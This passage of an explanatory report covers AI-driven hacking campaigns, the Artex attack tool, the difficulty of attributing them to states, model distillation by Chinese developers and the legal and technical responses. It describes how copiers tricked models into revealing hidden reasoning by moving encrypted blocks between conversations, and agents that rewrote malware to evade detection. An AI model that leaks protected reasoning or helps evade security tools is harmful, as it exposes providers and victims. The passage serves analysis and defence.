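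Within days, Murray (2025) reported in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that experts had questions. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Without them, nobody else could confirm the attacks or compare them with those of known Chinese groups.

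The complaint is fair, but indicators would mainly have supported the first step. They might have shown that GTG-1002 used the same servers as a known group, but the link to the Chinese state would then have depended on how strong the evidence was for that group's sponsor. Anthropic's logs are probably very good evidence of what the operators did, but they are likely to be much poorer evidence of sponsorship, because a user has little reason to tell Claude who is paying him. In September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than most of the coverage in 2025.

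In its September report, Anthropic answered some of the criticism by publishing indicators for several operations. In one, a Russian-speaking group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect the phones and computers of guests connected with Ukraine. The report notes that Microsoft had described the same method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic could see the operators' instructions to Claude, so its evidence probably overlaps little with Microsoft's, and their agreement is stronger evidence than ConnectWise's agreement with Microsoft. Their agreement confirms that the attacks took place, but not that Russia's foreign intelligence service ran them.

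### One hacking tool, many users

Artex is a free program that connects to almost any AI model and uses it to break into computer networks. Its author published it in the summer of 2026 for security testing. The Wall Street Journal identified him as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of attacks and denied responsibility for them, but copies and a commercial version remain available, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point found 2,557 systems that had run Artex's control panel.

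| Suspected user | Targets | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, which Microsoft calls China-aligned | Hundreds of organisations, including ConnectWise | Microsoft has followed its activity back to 2021 |
| Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike calls a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | CrowdStrike has tracked its servers, malware and targets since 2021 |
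| A Chinese speaker, probably after money | South Korean banks | Use of Artex, prompts in Chinese |
| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | Police arrested seven suspects |
| Hackers linked to China, according to US officials | Systems connected with the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department | Nothing published |

Much of the table comes from the FBI's November alert, which iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) summarises. Amazon also reported that "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" used Artex to steal keys to AI models, then used those keys to pay for the search for more. Of these campaigns, this one is the closest to an attack on AI, but the term "Chinese-nexus" leaves open whether any of the groups worked for the Chinese state.

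Artex has so many users that finding it on a victim's network hardly narrows the search. CrowdStrike nevertheless gave the tool's Chinese origin as one of two reasons for its "moderate confidence" that the bank attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. That is weak evidence, since the South Korean gang used Artex too. The other reason, that the prompts were written in Chinese, is much better. The choice of AI model is not much help either. Greig reports that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, are the most common on attackers' Artex systems. The FBI says this is because they are capable and cheap and don't refuse requests presented as security testing, but those advantages would appeal to a hacker in any country.

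CrowdStrike also had evidence from a CV that the bank attacker had asked Claude to write. It was for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Maoming, in southern China, and included an education history. CrowdStrike thought the details were probably the attacker's own. But The Business Times reported that a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. A criminal might well put somebody else's details in a CV. If the identification is right, it establishes who the operator was but gives no sign that a government was involved.

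The attacks on American agencies are much harder to assess. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using Artex against the agencies. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI's alert neither connected Artex with these breaches nor blamed China for them. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not establish that the same group was responsible. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation". President Trump seemed to accept the general idea, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us", but offered no evidence about these cases.

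Headlines can also make a link to a state sound firmer than it is. Microsoft called the group it blamed for the ConnectWise attacks "China-aligned", but the headline of Greig (2026) is *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The article itself calls the group "government-aligned".

### Is skill still a clue?

Investigators have often suspected a state when an attack needed rare skills or a large team. Anthropic now claims that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI gives individuals abilities that only well-funded groups used to have. One of its examples is the French-speaking hacker with the stolen keys, who exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. The group in Changsha, which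 included at least two undergraduates, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

Governments and individuals can now carry out attacks with the same software. In August 2026 Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack by AI agents that had reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) reports that the ministry did not publicly blame a state. The attacker had built the system from two free programs, including one called Hermes Agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the security company Unit 42 found a lone hacker in Zhuhai, China, also using Hermes Agent.

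Scale has become a poor clue too, because it costs so little. Researchers estimated that Vapor Panda used about 1.4 billion tokens of input for each attempted intrusion. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that comes to

1,400 × $0.10 = $140

or $28,000 for 200 organisations. Many criminals could afford that.

The choice of target also reveals less about the attacker than it used to. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in search of an unreleased AI model, which a foreign intelligence service might also want. The group was previously known for stealing data from hotel booking systems. It stole several providers' keys from one AI vendor but never reached the model. Without knowing the group's history, Anthropic could easily have mistaken the attempt for state espionage.

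AI can also remove clues other than skill. The Russian-speaking group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks had agents that rewrote its malware whenever a security product recognised it, which makes shared code harder to find. The Changsha group's agents kept working while their owners were away, so the hours of activity would not reliably reveal the group's time zone.

Even so, investigators identify many attackers. Skill is only one of their clues, and hackers who adopt a new tool often keep their old servers, methods and targets. CrowdStrike recognised Vapor Panda this way, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, says in the article that AI has mainly made existing methods faster and more widespread. In the ConnectWise case, the attacker's agents kept using the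 same range of internet addresses as they moved on to the company's customers, Infosecurity Magazine reports. This helped to connect the later break-ins with the first one.

Investigators also have a new kind of evidence, because people who use AI agents have to write down what they want. CrowdStrike found the supposed CV in records of the bank attacker's AI sessions. Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured Artex systems, and Unit 42 identified the Zhuhai hacker's aliases and interests partly from his public programming account. This evidence is most useful for identifying operators. A state agency can avoid leaving much of it by giving its hackers separate work accounts and ordering them not to discuss their employer. It can also run an open model on its own computers, as Vapor Panda may have done, so that no AI company has a copy of the instructions.

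## What have governments and AI companies done about it?

American AI companies have banned suspected copiers' accounts, hidden more of their models' reasoning and shared information about the campaigns. The US government has mostly issued warnings, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had punished any company for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is not a crime in itself, although some ways of getting the answers are.

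### What Washington has done

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill | Through committee on 22 April; not passed by mid-November |
| 23 April | White House memo on distillation | Promises of help to AI companies; no penalties |
| 24 April | Warnings to other governments and a formal message to Beijing | China rejected the accusations |
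| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Lifted by 30 June, along with those on Mythos 5 |
| June | Plan to blacklist over 100 Chinese companies | Not carried out |
| July | Talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | No concrete commitments |
| 8 September | Advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | Three recommendations to AI companies |
| 22 October | AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill | Sent to committee |
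| 19 November | Licences for Chinese companies' use of overseas AI chips | In force |

In the April memo, the White House promised to tell AI companies what it knew about copying campaigns, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, which Uren calls "borderline funny" because it doesn't commit the government to taking any. Defense One (2026) notes that the memo names no companies. The White House also conceded that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reports.

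The Model Theft Act would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have 180 days to identify the copiers and the networks that supply their fake accounts, and would publish a list of offenders. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to buy American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The government would have to document any material help from foreign governments and assess how much distillation contributes to the copiers' models, the two points on which the public evidence is weakest. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November.

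The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have the US standards agency write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing distillation, but it sets no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Three other bills, which the Senate has included in its annual defence bill, have better prospects, but they deal with chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

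The export controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. They began two days after Anthropic's 10 June letter to two senators about Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Uren thinks such controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. They also did not cover Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Alibaba's campaign targeted according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

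Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. Uren says the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) says in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. That month, however, the State Department sanctioned five companies over Linwei Ding's theft from Google, so the government is willing to penalise Chinese companies for some ways of acquiring AI technology.

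### China, the European Union and Britain

In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package that encourages distillation as a technique for making smaller industrial models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, found that the government's documents do not tell companies to distil American models. At the Chengdu talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

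China's regulator has some law it could apply. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Beijing has instead threatened countermeasures against American sanctions.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and its preamble mentions model theft. The requirement mainly concerns break-ins and leaks, and it does not penalise a company that distils another company's model. Britain has no specific law on distillation, though its copyright law differs from America's in a way that could matter.

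### Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

Few if any courts have applied existing law to distillation, so both sides argue from older cases about other kinds of copying.

| Area of law | Best argument for the AI company | Best argument for the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The copier agreed not to train a rival model on the answers | A company that buys logged conversations never agreed to anything |
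| Copyright | British law can protect text that no human wrote | American law requires a human author |
| Trade secrets | The reasoning is hidden, and fake identities are an improper way to get it | Reverse engineering is legal |
| Computer misuse | The copier kept returning after the company banned it | Breaking a rule about how to use a service isn't hacking |

The AI company's simplest claim is breach of contract. If Orlo, the invented company from earlier, opens an account in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers, it breaks its agreement, and the AI company can close the account and sue. If Orlo uses a transfer station, the reseller holds the account, and the AI company may find it hard to show that Orlo agreed to the terms. American courts may also refuse to enforce terms that give a company copyright-like control over material it doesn't own. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed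 X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the social network, partly for that reason. Orlo could cite that case, but X's users wrote those posts, whereas Claude's answers come from the model Orlo wants to copy.

US copyright law gives AI companies little help against model copying. The US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their customers any rights they hold in their models' answers, so they might be suing over something they don't own. A British law of 1988 does protect computer-generated works, and treats whoever made the arrangements for creating the work as its author. For a chatbot's answer, that could be the customer who wrote the prompt. The British government has also consulted on abolishing the rule.

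A trade-secret claim is stronger for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers, which the provider sells to anyone. American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain it by misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes from a website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote there. An AI company could similarly argue that millions of answers taken together are a trade secret, even if no single answer is.

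The main American computer-misuse law punishes access without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren* that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not break that law by searching it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, Orlo would not be hacking if it trained on answers it got through a valid account. But in 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. Copiers who replace each banned account with a new one are in a similar position.

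Using stolen payment cards or someone else's identity to access a model is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. However, the person who did it may work for a proxy service and know nothing about the company that trained on the model's answers.

### Did the AI companies do the same thing?

Writers and artists have accused AI companies of training on their work without permission, and many people see no difference between this and distillation. The objection is particularly awkward for Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Because Anthropic defends training on other people's books as fair, it can't easily call it theft when someone trains on its model's answers.

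In that lawsuit, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training and on how Anthropic got the books. He found that training on them was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The same reasoning could allow Moonshot to train on Claude's answers but not to get them through fraudulent accounts. That would suggest Anthropic's strongest complaint is about the fraud rather than the distillation.

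AI companies can reply that someone who copies a model is building a direct rival to it, whereas a model trained on a novel does something quite different from the novel. Many authors disagree, since AI models can now write books that compete with theirs. The objection is a good reason not to give AI companies more protection than authors have, but it does not make it legal to use fake accounts.

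### Finding the accounts

Checking each account separately often fails to detect model copying. In late September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That averages about four requests per user, fewer than an ordinary customer might send in a few minutes.

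A provider therefore has to look at accounts in groups:

1. It looks for accounts that have something in common, such as a payment card, an internet address or an unusually similar prompt.
2. It examines what the whole group is asking for. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking request for data analysis, which becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.
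3. It searches for other accounts that behave the same way. OpenAI's search led from the first 4,000 users to a group of more than 15,000.
4. It bans or restricts the accounts and watches for replacements.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used more heavily than one person could manage. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used these to get access.

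OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July and attributes the core of it to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how often the extraction succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that design changes improved its Kimi K3 model, and denied that distillation was responsible.

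### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning trace, or nothing, but the model still needs the full trace to continue a conversation. To avoid storing the trace, some providers encrypt it and send it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The provider's system then decrypts it for the model.

The operators of the July campaign got around this by copying a block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write out what it contained. OpenAI's own system decrypted the block for them, so they did not have to break the encryption. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had done much the same with Claude's thinking signatures.

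Independent researchers found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how they gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out as plain text. They tested this in early July and reported it to the companies. After the companies acknowledged the report, the attack no longer worked.

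OpenAI has since made it harder to use a block outside the account and model family it came from, and it withholds answers that seem to reveal hidden reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic has separated its models from one another and stopped users from altering a conversation's history. This also affects honest developers, who sometimes edit the history to shorten it or correct a mistake. Customers who see only a summary also find it harder to work out why a model went wrong.

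OpenAI still has to extend its protections to the versions of its models that other companies host. Hiding a trace also doesn't stop a copier from asking the model to write a new explanation of the finished answer, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude.

### Spoiling the answers

The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, so that training on them is less useful. Inserting mistakes may not be enough, because the student model in the s1 experiment improved greatly even though nearly half the solutions used to train it were wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that interfere with learning but leave the answer useful.

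Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Before choosing each word, the teacher model consults a small model that stands in for the copier's student. It uses this stand-in to estimate how much each possible word would harm a student trained on it:

score = log(teacher's probability) + strength × estimated harm

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the estimated harm is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Setting the strength to 1 changes the probabilities to 46% and 54%, and setting it to 2 changes them to 24% and 76%. The customer's answer is no worse if both words suit it, but if only the first is right, the customer gets a worse answer more often.

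Savani and colleagues found this trade-off in tests on maths problems. Students trained on the altered text did much worse than students trained on normal text from an equally accurate teacher, but higher settings also made the teacher less accurate. The teacher had only about seven billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

Other researchers rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Jiayu Ding and colleagues (2025) removed the model's self-talk and reordered its intermediate conclusions, leaving readers with the same information. A model with 32 billion weights scored 54.2% on the AIME 2024 maths competition after training on the original traces, and 46.9% after training on the rewritten ones. That difference of about two problems out of 30 would slow copying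 but hardly prevent it.

Xinhang Ma and colleagues (2026) reported that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces could strongly reduce their value for training without making the teacher's answers less accurate. These experiments matter most for providers that show full traces, and the leading American companies mostly hide them already.

Altering answers only for suspected copiers protects most customers, but some honest ones will be caught by mistake. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would worsen the answers given to 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. A customer whose account is closed can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out, which could be dangerous in medicine or engineering.

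The advisory says some copiers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without affecting legitimate customers, but it gave no results.

### Sharing what they know

A copier that loses its accounts with one provider can move to another, or reach the same model through a cloud company. Providers that exchange details of fake accounts, payment cards and prompts can recognise the copier sooner. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also includes Anthropic and Google.

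American competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information on distillation. Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little because they did not know what the law allowed rivals to tell each other. The Just Security article argues that a narrow exchange of security information would probably be legal, but that company lawyers will delay it until the government confirms this. The competition authorities did so for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014, and its author's organisation has asked them to do the same for distillation.

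### Have the defences slowed the copiers?

Some evidence suggests that defences against distillation have slowed Zhipu. The company had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but did not. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters that better protection against distillation was partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but a model can be late for many reasons. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, so the defences had not stopped its work.

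According to Infobae, Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 after it gave up trying to copy Fable. Better defences on one model may therefore push copiers towards an older one, which is still useful to developers whose own models are weaker.

The new chip rule will probably matter more for the largest models. Since 19 November, certain data centres outside China have needed a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the defences against distillation to affect smaller updates first, and the rule to affect the long training runs behind flagship models. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months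 to a year or more.

### Would punishing companies work better?

Uren argues that the grey market will outlast any enforcement short of a complete ban. It has so many customers besides AI developers that if the authorities close one proxy, it will be profitable for another to replace it. Anthropic has banned accounts and seen new ones appear, which supports this argument.

But the government can deter the market's largest customers without shutting it down. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation and risk very little, and that only the US government can impose consequences serious enough to change that. In its June letter, Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that the Chinese company does business in the United States. Uren finds action against particular companies "more promising", though he doubts Washington would damage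 its relations with Beijing over distillation.

Zhipu's case suggests that blacklisting a company is not enough to stop it from copying models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic accuses it of copying Claude in the summer of 2026. Zhipu had no obvious reason to stop, because the government had not listed it for distillation and had not offered to remove it if it stopped. Just Security makes a similar argument for optional penalties, which the president could threaten, postpone or withdraw depending on what a company does.

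IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the US government link its distillation policy to chip access. Under the chip rule, the Commerce Department considers each licence separately, so it could refuse computing power to a company that keeps copying models. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, this would affect Moonshot and Alibaba most because they rely heavily on overseas data centres.

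Penalties would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed company, and businesses that have built products on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using them. A penalty can't undo the copying once a developer has published its model's weights, because other Chinese companies can already download them. A company that wanted to avoid blame could also switch to buying logged conversations.
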